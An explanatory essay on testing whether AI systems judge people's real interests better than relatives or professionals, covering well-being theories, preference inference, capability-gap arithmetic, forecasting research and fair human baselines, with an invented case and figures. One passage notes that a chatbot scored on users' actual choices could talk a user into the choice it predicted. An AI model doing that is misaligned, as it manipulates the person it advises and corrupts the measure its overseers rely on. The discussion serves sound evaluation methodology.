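# When AI Can Judge a Person's Real Interests Better Than People Can, and How to Measure It

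## What counts as a person's real interests, and what a capability gap is

A person's real interests are what is in fact good for that person, which may differ from what the person asks for or chooses at the moment. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what this good consists in, while doctors, economists and financial advisers have relied on working definitions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) puts the number of people who use standalone AI systems at more than one billion a month. Some of them ask which treatment to choose, how to save, or whether to leave a job or a partner. To find out whether an AI system can judge what is best for them more accurately than they, a relative or a professional can, we first have to define "best for them" and specify whose judgment we are comparing with the system's.

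Nadia, an invented example, is a 34-year-old accountant who earns 52,000 a year. A firm in a city four hours away has offered her a job paying 68,000. Her sister, most of her friends and the choir she has sung in for nine years are where she lives now. The offer expires on Friday, and on Thursday night she asks a chatbot to draft an acceptance email.

Nadia asks for an email, and by sending it she chooses to go. Neither her request nor her choice settles whether going is good for her. Tax will take about 5,000 of the extra 16,000 and higher rent about 9,000, and she has not worked this out. She may also be accepting mainly to get the deadline over with. Turning the offer down could have been a mistake too, since she might have done it out of habit and missed a life that suited her better. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart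 who does not know that they are incompatible, and a person who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because they have never tasted it.

The chatbot is a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next, then tune it to answer requests, often by having people rank its answers and training it to produce more like the higher-ranked ones. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that this procedure isn't tied to any particular set of values, and that people's rankings need not match a fuller idea of a good life. So the LLM will probably write Nadia an excellent email, but judging the move is a different ability that someone has to test separately.

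### Pleasure, desire and lists

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a highly paid job many miles from friends and family as an example of weighing one part of well-being against another. In such a choice, Nadia would weigh different things under each family of theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured each experience by its duration and intensity, so on his view Nadia should go if her days there, empty evenings included, will feel better in total. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, while you believed they were real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want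 to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. Hedonists reply that pleasure comes most reliably to people who pursue other things for their own sake, so distrust of the machine may be an instinct that serves pleasure. If Nozick is right, questionnaires about feelings can't fully measure well-being, because a person can feel fine and still have lost something that matters.

Desire theorists say instead that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. Economists adopted this idea partly because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices can be observed and seem to reveal preferences. But if any present desire counts, then an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head to get back at his mother would benefit from pulling the trigger, because that is what he wants at that moment. Counting desires over a whole life avoids this result but faces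 another objection. Derek Parfit imagines a free and harmless drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict then satisfies. Adding up all those satisfied desires makes addiction look like a wonderful life. One can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, but an orphan raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk only because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener outside, even if such a life might be better for him.

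The monk's case leads many desire theorists to appeal to *informed* desire, on which the best life is the one a person would want if they knew all the relevant non-evaluative facts. This view still faces a hard case in John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others conclude that desire doesn't make things good, and that people desire friendship or achievement because they already think these are worth having.

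That second group tends towards objective lists, on which items such as knowledge or friendship benefit a person whether or not the person wants them. Critics call this élitist. One answer is a hybrid, where the items count only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Another is to put autonomy on the list. But if living by her own decisions is part of Nadia's good, then an adviser, human or artificial, who is right about the job and simply steers her into it has still deprived her of something good. The theory of well-being is also separate from the ethics of interference, so someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to impose it on them.

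### The fully informed adviser

The ideal-adviser theory is a well-developed form of the informed-desire view, and it comes close to describing what people hope an AI adviser might be. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no faults in reasoning from means to ends. The question is then what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Asking what A+ wants for himself would not help, because A+ already knows everything and so, for example, has no wish to learn more.

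Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which introspection often fails to detect, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how dull he would find them. Another traveller, Tad, does want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that the adviser's verdict follows from those facts. He also expects such an adviser's recommendations to correlate well with the person's physical and psychological well-being, so a tester may be able to check the advice against what happens afterwards.

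*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains why the theory relies on the fully informed self's advice instead of its desires. If a labourer's fully informed self has learnt mathematics and come to love proving theorems, that love has little bearing on the labourer's good. Asking for advice is meant to avoid this problem.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses a similar case to Nadia's from the same debate, in which a Harvard professor is weighing a job offer in Los Angeles. The philosopher Richard Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new position after "cognitive psychotherapy", Brandt's term for repeatedly and vividly confronting one's desires with the relevant facts.

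Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. The adviser has to know what each life would be like for the person living it, and the writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes the resulting dilemma. If the adviser remembers each life while sampling the next, then trying a monk's life after a cook's means trying it without the monk's innocence, which is not the life the monk lives. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts reached in different lives may conflict, with nothing to determine which is correct. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

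Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks whether people can evaluate their options only from inside the lives those options offer. A review by Norlin (1995) separates two arguments in her article. The first is that a person's good should connect with what that person cares about, but a fully informed adviser may care about other things. For example, to grasp how much someone's blunt remarks hurt her friends, the adviser needs empathy that the person herself may lack, so she may not care about the advice. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes the same worry as one of alienation: why should people take an interest in their own good if it need not connect with their motivations? Rosati's second argument is that the adviser is incoherent, because someone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a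 life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

Shemmer adds that an adviser needs more than knowledge to decide what to recommend, which is a problem for machines as much as for imaginary selves. An informed self could want leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual person, but that would show only that the informed self has a perverse desire. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote the other person's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define.

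These arguments seem to seriously weaken the full-information theory as a definition of well-being, but they do less damage to it as a guide to measurement. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require knowing everything there is to know, not to those that require only what the person is capable of knowing. Gwern observes that Sobel's dilemma needs an adviser who never errs, and that most of it disappears if the adviser only has to be good. In his 2009 paper, Sobel defends the appeal to informed desires against the philosopher David Enoch, who had asked why anyone should idealise desires unless there is an independent truth for them to track, as one repairs a watch because there is a correct time. Sobel answers that people ought to judge an option in the light of what it would really be like. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers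 cleanse the palate between flavours, vary the order and keep everyone from knowing which answer anyone hopes for.

Although nobody can build Nadia-Plus, it is possible to show Nadia the after-rent figure, send her to the new city for three days, introduce her to two people who made the same move, and give her a week without a deadline.

### Four standards a tester can use

A test needs a standard against which to score judgements about someone's interests. Four standards are practical enough to use, and each roughly corresponds to a position in the arguments above.

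The easiest standard to measure is the person's **actual choice**. Nadia either took the job or she did not, and a tester can collect thousands of such choices without asking anyone what a good life is. This standard respects people's authority over their own lives and reflects reasons that no outsider knows. But it also counts choices as correct when people made them by mistake, in a panic or after misreading a contract. An adviser can also change the choice it is supposed to predict. If a system talks Nadia into accepting the job and is then scored on whether she accepted, the score measures its persuasiveness.

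**Informed and considered choice** is what Nadia chooses, or says she would choose, after receiving the relevant facts and time to think. It is a modest version of Railton's adviser that can be built in practice. People who decide for a patient who cannot speak use a related standard, substituted judgement, under which they try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Informed choice removes ignorance and haste but not a lifelong blind spot, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them. Railton adds in a footnote that giving people the information needed to reveal their interests may disturb the psychology one wanted to observe, much as asking about preferences tends to change the preferences people report. For example, if Nadia spends three days in a new city to learn whether she would like living there, she may become infatuated with it.

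Testers can also wait and measure **later well-being** through life satisfaction, mood, health or whether Nadia regrets the move. This checks the judgment against what actually happened, as in the cases of Lonnie and Tad. But the tester has to choose a measure, which reopens the dispute between hedonists and their critics, and also a date to measure it. Nadia also lives only one of the two lives, so any claim that she would have been happier at home rests on an estimate, usually drawn from similar people who stayed.

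The remaining option is an **outside norm**, a correct answer set by experts or by a formal model. For example, economists' life cycle model calculates how much a household should save and spend at each age. Such a norm gives an answer for every case, immediately and in advance, and can reveal errors that the person would never notice. But it includes only what its makers put in, so a model of lifetime earnings leaves out the value a person gets from singing in a choir.

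Suppose the chatbot recommends accepting because Nadia's messages sound excited, while her sister recommends staying. The table shows one possible set of results, all invented.

| Standard | Result in Nadia's case | Adviser who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | She accepts on Thursday night | Chatbot |
| Informed and considered choice | With the budget, the visit and a week to think, she would decline | Sister |
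| Later well-being, after one year | Less satisfied than similar people who stayed | Sister |
| Later well-being, after five years | More satisfied than similar people who stayed | Chatbot |
| Outside norm: a lifetime earnings model | Accepting gives the higher total | Chatbot |

Each adviser's advice is the same in both rows. Someone could report that the machine knew Nadia better than her sister did by publishing only the top row, or report the opposite by publishing only the second.

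### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

No system, however clever, can work out both what people want and where they go wrong from their behavior alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this requires further assumptions, so watching what people do in more situations does not remove the need to choose a standard.

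A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The planner, *p*, turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, haste and bias. An observer sees only the policy, *π*, which is what the person does in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the evidence if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

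Shrink Nadia's world to two actions, go and stay, and suppose the observer sees her go. At least three pairs fit perfectly:

- She values going at 1 and staying at 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest value.
- She values going at 0 and staying at 1, and her planner picks the action with the *lowest* value.
- She values both at 0, and her planner outputs "go" whatever the values are.

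A more human explanation also fits: she cares most about her sister, and the salary dazzled her. In general, any reward function can be paired with some planner to yield the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given, as the one in the last pair does. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the full policy. Such an observer could predict Nadia's response to every offer from every city and still not know her reward function.

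A learner that prefers simpler explanations still can't rule out the second and third pairs, however silly they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Flipping the sign of both halves of any pair adds only a few characters, so "wants to go and chooses well" and "wants to stay and unfailingly chooses the worst" are about equally simple. The degenerate pairs, including the planner that ignores values altogether, are near the minimum possible length. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, since it has to record how strong each bias is, down to why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture with good arguments behind it. The rest is a theorem, given a reasonable programming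 language (one could always rig a language in which the right answer is the shortest).

Their poker example shows the problem without any perverse planners. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants to win Bob's money and, having worked out the odds, expects to. Or she may be attracted to Bob, read his confidence as a sign of four tens, and call to flatter him with a big win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice acts the same way and is rational in both cases.

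We could tell these explanations apart if we could see whether Alice based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. We could also watch her play a hand in which she knew what Bob held, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that drawing the obvious conclusion from such a hand already assumes a great deal about how people work. They call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree.

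A tester might assume that if Nadia reverses a choice after learning the true rent, her original choice was a mistake. The tester would then collect her choices before and after she sees the figure. Or the tester might assume that she has a particular bias of known form, such as giving too little weight to the distant future, and estimate its size along with her preferences, as some researchers have done. Her own account of her reasons is useful data too, if the tester also assumes that she can report them.

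The four standards are assumptions of this kind. A tester who scores against actual choice assumes a planner without faults. One who scores against informed choice assumes that facts and time remove the faults that matter. The other two standards place the reward function in later ratings or in an expert's model. A tester cannot determine which standard to adopt from behavioural data, however much there is. So even if a system can predict Nadia's every choice, that ability does not show that it knows what is good for her.

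### The capability gap

With a standard in hand, the comparison itself is simple arithmetic. The capability gap is the AI system's accuracy minus the human judge's accuracy, on the same cases and under the same standard:

gap = (share of cases the AI judges correctly) − (share the human judges correctly)

The second term is the human baseline. A positive gap means that the AI did better.

Suppose 200 people have job offers like Nadia's, and that the chatbot and a sibling of each person say "go" or "stay" in every case. (These figures are invented too.) The chatbot matches the person's actual choice in 150 cases (75%) and the siblings match it in 130 (65%), a gap of +10 points. If the standard is instead the person's informed and considered choice, the chatbot is right in 124 cases (62%) and the siblings in 140 (70%), a gap of −8 points. A headline that the AI "beats family members by ten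 points" would be accurate but close to useless, because it omits the standard used and the other standard reverses the result.

The gap depends on the human judge as much as on the standard. If career counsellors replace the siblings and get 116 of the 200 right against informed choice, the same chatbot with the same answers has a gap of +4. If the standard is actual choice and the human judge is the person choosing, that person is right by definition and the AI can at best tie, though a forecast the person made weeks earlier could be wrong. Experts are also right by definition when the standard is a norm they wrote. So the claim that an AI knows people's interests better than they do needs a standard other than their actual choices, and it can be no stronger than the case for that standard.

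The measured gap also depends on what information each judge has. Nadia's sister has known her for thirty years but has not seen the contract. The chatbot has the contract and a few hundred messages. If a tester gives both the same file, the tester learns who reasons better from that file, but this may put the sister at a disadvantage by excluding most of what she knows. If each uses whatever they would normally have, the tester learns whom Nadia would do better to ask, but not why. Both tests are reasonable, but a gap in one is weak evidence of a gap in the other.

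Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though some do more harm than others. A wrong "go" may leave Nadia with a broken lease and a choir that has filled her place, while a wrong "stay" means she misses a raise that another firm may offer next year. Suppose a wrong "go" does three times as much harm as a wrong "stay". Measured against informed choice, the chatbot made 76 errors. If 60 were wrong "go"s and 16 were wrong "stay"s, the total harm is 196. The counsellors, who are cautious, made 84 errors, but if only 24 were wrong "go"s and 60 were wrong "stay"s, their total is 132. The chatbot is four points more accurate but does about half as much harm again. For someone stuck in a dying town, a wrong "stay" might be the mistake that does three times the harm, and the totals would then be 108 for the chatbot and 204 for the counsellors.

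## How well people judge their own and other people's interests

Nadia, her sister and a career counsellor could each supply the human baseline for the chatbot, and they are good at different things. Psychologists have mostly studied how well people like Nadia predict their own future feelings, which they call affective forecasting. If the standard is later well-being, Nadia's prediction of how she will feel next year in the new city is one of the forecasts the chatbot has to beat.

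### Predicting one's own feelings

People predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they misjudge how much and for how long, according to the Happier Lives Institute's research review *Affective forecasting* (2022). Kidney patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, a year after a transplant, but it rose by 15. Students waiting for a random dormitory assignment expected the building to affect their happiness more than the social side would, although they said the social side mattered more when researchers asked them directly. The buildings differed a lot and so were easy to compare, as Nadia's two salaries are.

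One cause is that people focus on the event and forget everything else that will fill their days. Another is that they underestimate how well they will adapt to bad news. On a mood scale from −2 to +2, dialysis patients averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8, but the healthy people guessed that they would be at −0.4 on dialysis. The two groups may use the scale differently, however. The transplant study followed the same patients over time and found that they later remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. A tester therefore needs to get Nadia's rating before she moves, because her later memory of it would be unreliable.

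An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. A transplant that brings 15 points is still well worth having. If Nadia exaggerates the pleasure of the new job and the pain of leaving the choir by the same amount, she can still choose correctly.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the questionnaires produce part of the error. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the forecasting question to be about the event.

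Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked students how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won, then asked how they felt one to three days after he did. Among the 394 students with a clear favourite, those who rated their happiness in general had overestimated how strongly the result would affect them, as people usually do. Those who rated their happiness *about Obama's victory* had predicted it much more accurately: John McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between forecast and feeling (1 is a perfect match in ranking and spacing, 0 is none) was .30 for the general question and .89 for the specific one. The .89 probably overstates how well each student knew herself, because it pools both candidates' supporters, and anyone who knew only which candidate a student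 supported could have predicted much of how she would feel.

People do seem to misread the question. In a further experiment, between 75% and 81% of the students who answered a question about happiness "in general" said they had understood it to be about their candidate's win. Adding two questions that made the meaning clear also made people's forecasts less extreme. With those questions, students imagining a better exam grade than they expected put their general happiness at 7.38 out of 9, compared with 8.44 without them.

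Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists behind the original findings, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradict them and miscoded some they included. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remains after the exclusions and recoding their critics wanted. Studies keep finding overestimates. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, an experiment on allocation decisions, people whose offers succeeded expected their happiness to be 6.94 but rated it 6.34, and people whose offers failed expected their unhappiness to be 6.01 but rated it 5.52.

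Later work partly supports both sides. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) followed 643 students through a midterm exam and 706 US citizens through the 2016 election. People predicted how strongly they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would feel that way or how the event would affect their overall mood. The error about mood grew over time.

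Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) studied the case closest to Nadia's in *Using emotion to guide decisions*. They questioned 178 final-year medical students who were about to learn which hospital programme would train them for the next three to seven years. These students also predicted the intensity of their happiness better than its frequency or duration, and they reported relying mainly on intensity when they ranked the programmes. However, Carlson and colleagues cite earlier research in which life satisfaction is more closely related to how often people feel happy than to how intensely they feel it. The predictions also covered only one evening in the week after the announcement, so they are weak evidence of how well people foresee the years that follow.

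No single figure describes how well people predict their own future feelings, so the human baseline depends on what a tester measures. People are bad at predicting their general life satisfaction a year later, but much better at predicting how they will feel about the job itself.

### Asking someone who has already been there

Daniel Gilbert, the Harvard psychologist who co-wrote that reply, suggests that people ask someone who has had an experience instead of imagining it themselves. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates between female undergraduates and one of eight men. Before her date, each woman saw either the man's photograph and a short profile, or only a rating from 1 to 100 of how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. She then forecast her own enjoyment. Afterwards, she received the information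 she had missed, so that every woman had the same information before the date (National Geographic, *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*).

The women who forecast from the stranger's rating were off by 49% less. The paper reports 25 participants and press accounts report 33; the other eight presumably supplied the ratings, one for each man. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), 84% of the women still believed a profile would help them more with a future date. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a peer gave them an unflattering personality label. Knowing how one other student had reacted cut the error by 63%, compared with reading descriptions of the personality types.

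Gilbert and colleagues compared two kinds of information. The woman made the forecast herself in both groups, so the study doesn't show that a stranger could judge better than she could. The dating groups were also tiny, and results from five-minute conversations may not apply to decisions like marriage or a mortgage. The method probably works because people largely agree about what is pleasant, so one woman's rating of a man gives the next woman a rough estimate of how the average person would rate him. If so, it should fail where people differ most. Gilbert conceded to Time that for marriage, the only useful informant would be someone who had already been married to the same person, and he doubted that even this would help.

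The informant's experience also has to be recent, because people remember past happiness poorly. *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010) quotes Gilbert as saying that the one question about happiness people get right is how happy they are now. So Nadia would do best to ask someone who joined the firm this year how happy they are now. That person need not be a friend. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) found that a stranger's reaction is sometimes as useful as a friend's, and that a friend's advice about what you will like is sometimes no better than knowing how someone else felt.

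### What friends and professionals know

Nadia's feelings in the new city will depend partly on what she does there, such as whether she talks to her neighbours or joins another choir. Her sister may be better than Nadia at judging what she will do. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry. Vazire also proposed that others are more accurate on traits that are plainly good or bad to have, such as intelligence, because self-image biases how people judge themselves. Vazire tested the idea on 165 volunteers by comparing ratings with objective measures.

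In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Vazire does not blame vanity, since people close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves. Those outside ratings, though often generous, were still higher for the cleverer and better-looking people. Vazire advises trusting the person about their own mental and emotional life. For visible behaviour, *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, describes a study in which acquaintances predicted how assertive or talkative someone would be in a laboratory better than the person did, in nearly every comparison.

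None of this research measured interests, and knowing that Nadia is talkative isn't enough to know whether she should move. But the research suggests that the sister would be good at judging whether Nadia will make friends and worse at judging how lonely she will feel until then.

A friend or relative has known Nadia for years and remembers which decisions she came to regret. But they may also want something for themselves, as a sister who would miss her might. Closeness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as researchers have found with surrogates, who decide for patients who cannot. A career counsellor has seen many people face the same choice and knows about contracts and pay. If she hears how those decisions turned out, she also knows roughly how often such moves go well, though a simple formula may estimate this just as accurately. But she met Nadia an hour ago, and has to fill the gaps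 in what she knows about her with general beliefs about what people want.

People can badly misjudge how others feel and what they need. The Happier Lives Institute describes a survey in which healthy people guessed that people with conditions such as diabetes or asthma would rate their happiness at 3.9 out of 9. The patients rated it at 5.9 on average, and the healthy people rated their own at 6.3. Charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate their physical needs at 8.84 out of 10 and their need for things like meaning and purpose at 6.81. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. Professionals with more experience of these groups might do better, but a tester would have to check.

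### Retest agreement

People also give different answers to the same question on different days, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose 200 people say whether they would accept an offer like Nadia's, then answer again two weeks later. If 160 give the same answer both times, retest agreement is 80%. If a chatbot correctly predicts 150 of the second answers, its accuracy is 75%.

How good the chatbot's score of 150 out of 200 is depends on why people change their answers. Suppose 120 of them have firm views and always repeat them, while the other 80 have no view and in effect toss a coin. Half of those 80 will repeat their answer by luck, which brings the total who repeat themselves to 160. Nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time, so a perfect judge of these people would also score 160, only ten more than the chatbot.

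Alternatively, everyone might have a leaning and express it with probability *q* each time. Two answers match when the person expresses the leaning twice or departs from it twice:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.80, so *q* ≈ 0.89

A judge who knew everyone's leaning would then be right about 89% of the time, or in about 177 cases, which leaves the chatbot more room to improve. For any mix of firm, leaning and undecided people, the highest possible score is between 80% and 89%, provided that nobody's leaning changes between answers and nobody repeats an answer just because they remember it. A score of 75% is therefore close to the best possible, and very close if most of the switching comes from undecided people.

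A coin flip would have scored 50%, so the chatbot earned 25 of the 30 points available above chance, or 25 of 39 with the higher ceiling. Some testers might instead divide 75 by 80 and report 94% of the possible accuracy, which is a bit generous because it includes the points a coin flip would earn.

Inconsistent answers also shrink the measured capability gap. If the chatbot gets 150 of the 200 people right and the siblings again get 130, the raw gap is ten points. If 80 of those people answer at random, the chatbot and the siblings should each get about 40 of them right. Among the 120 with firm views, the chatbot then gets about 110 right (92%) and the siblings about 90 (75%), a gap of 17 points.

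Testers have to ask people the same questions twice to find the ceiling on prediction accuracy. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a public dataset of 2,058 people in the United States who answered four rounds of questions, the last of which repeated 17 tasks from earlier rounds. The researchers give an LLM a written profile of each participant to build a digital twin, a model set up to answer as that person would. Participants' own earlier answers can serve as a human baseline for the twins, because retest agreement measures how accurately people predict their later answers by repeating their earlier ones.

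### Choosing a fair human baseline

A tester still has to decide which humans to use and what to give them. The average sibling is a sensible comparison if the question is whether people in general would do better to ask the chatbot. If the system might replace a good counsellor, it should be compared with good counsellors. To find the best counsellor, the tester should choose the top scorer on one set of cases and score that person again on another, because the first score is partly luck. If 20 counsellors each judge 50 cases and all have a true accuracy of 65%, the top scorer will typically get about 78% by luck alone. People also consult more than one adviser. Three judges who are each right 65% of the time and err independently reach 72% by majority vote, though a sister and two friends who all want Nadia to stay are far from independent.

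The time, information and tools given to the people in a test can each change the result more than replacing one AI system with another. Nadia can judge better with a rent calculator and a recent recruit's phone number than she can without them at eleven on Thursday night. If the system's users would otherwise have had a week and a spreadsheet, the people it is tested against should have them too.

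Two published checklists cover most of what a tester should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences between their test and the AI's. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for AI benchmarks, adds the score random guessing would get and the lowest and highest scores the measure allows. For judgements about interests, the highest score has to account for how closely people's answers match when they are asked again.

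A tester can easily make the human side of a comparison unfairly weak without meaning to. Suppose the tester pays strangers online by the case to read two paragraphs about Nadia and predict how happy she will be "in general", while the chatbot reads the contract and a few hundred of her messages. Most of the strangers think the question is about her happiness with the job, but the chatbot's instructions specify that it is about her whole life. The chatbot wins by fifteen points, but the tester hasn't compared it with anyone who knows Nadia well, such as her sister.

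## Which tasks favour an AI and which favour a human

A fair test takes months and covers only a few kinds of decision, so a tester should predict beforehand which judge will do better and why. The prediction depends on why each judge makes mistakes. Nadia's sister might not know something important, might lean towards "stay" in every case, or might give different answers on different days.

### Three sources of error

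Suppose the judges forecast how satisfied people with offers like Nadia's will be a year later. The tester scores each forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the rating the person eventually gives. The average squared error splits into three parts:

average squared error = missing information + systematic bias + noise

Missing information is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical to the judge. If two women have the same salary, rent and age, and one ends up delighted while the other is miserable, a judge who sees only those facts has to be wrong about at least one of them. Systematic bias is how far the judge's usual forecast for such people lies from their true average. Noise is how much the judge's forecasts for the same case vary from one occasion to the next. With *Y* for the outcome, *X* for what the judge knows, *f* for the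 forecast and *f̄* for the judge's average forecast on the same facts, the formula is:

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f̄* − E[*Y* | *X*])²] + E[Var(*f* | *X*)]

It holds exactly as long as the judge's day-to-day variation is unrelated to the outcome. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use this kind of split to explain why lives are hard to predict. They call the error from missing information "irreducible error", because no method can reduce it without giving the judge more facts, and they call the rest "learning error".

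The figures below are invented, and scaled so that a judge who forecasts the average for everyone has an error of 1.

| Judge | Missing information | Systematic bias | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The chatbot is more accurate although it has less information, because the sister's bias and inconsistency add more error than her extra knowledge removes. Private facts might matter more if the offer were a marriage proposal. If that raised the chatbot's error from missing information to 0.45, its total error would be 0.52 and the sister would be more accurate. The two are equally accurate when the chatbot's error from missing information is 0.38.

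Fairly small changes to the procedure can also reverse the result. If the sister makes three independent forecasts on different days and averages them, her noise falls to a third, or 0.05, and her total falls to 0.35, slightly below the chatbot's. If Nadia instead spends ten minutes telling the chatbot what her sister knows, its missing information might fall to 0.20 and its total to 0.27.

Noise is the easiest part to measure. The tester gives a judge each case twice and takes half the average squared difference between the answers. A judge is biased when the judge's forecasts for some group of people are too high or too low on average. Error from missing information is much harder to measure, because the tester would need many people who look the same to the judge. In practice, testers often estimate it as the error left over after subtracting noise and bias.

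### Formulas against professionals

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of people's predictions with those of simple formulas. Most involved clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians tended to ignore base rates, meaning how often an outcome happens overall.

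Noise also made clinicians less accurate, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test scores whether 861 patients with known diagnoses were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight that clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used the same scores and the clinician's mistaken weights, so its main advantage was that it applied them consistently.

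Later reviews found a smaller and less uniform advantage for formulas. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting job turnover, suicide attempts and choice of occupation. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for formulas in the most rigorous studies. The advantage was 17% for predicting violent or criminal behaviour.

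Diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that these rules are rarely better than doctors. Usually one method misses fewer cases of disease and the other raises fewer false alarms. But Grove and colleagues had listed throat infections and gut disorders among the diagnoses where formulas clearly did better, so whether a rule beats a doctor probably depends on the disease and the rule.

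This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Researchers fit such formulas to recorded outcomes, and a formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same numbers. LLM training uses rankings made before anyone knows whether the advice was good, and an LLM's answer may change when the user rewords the question. So if a chatbot does better than Nadia's sister, it will be for somewhat different reasons.

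### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders who decide well in seconds. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation has to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the professional needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

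Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually drew out the clues the nurses were using. Some of these clues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects whatever the public knows about it.

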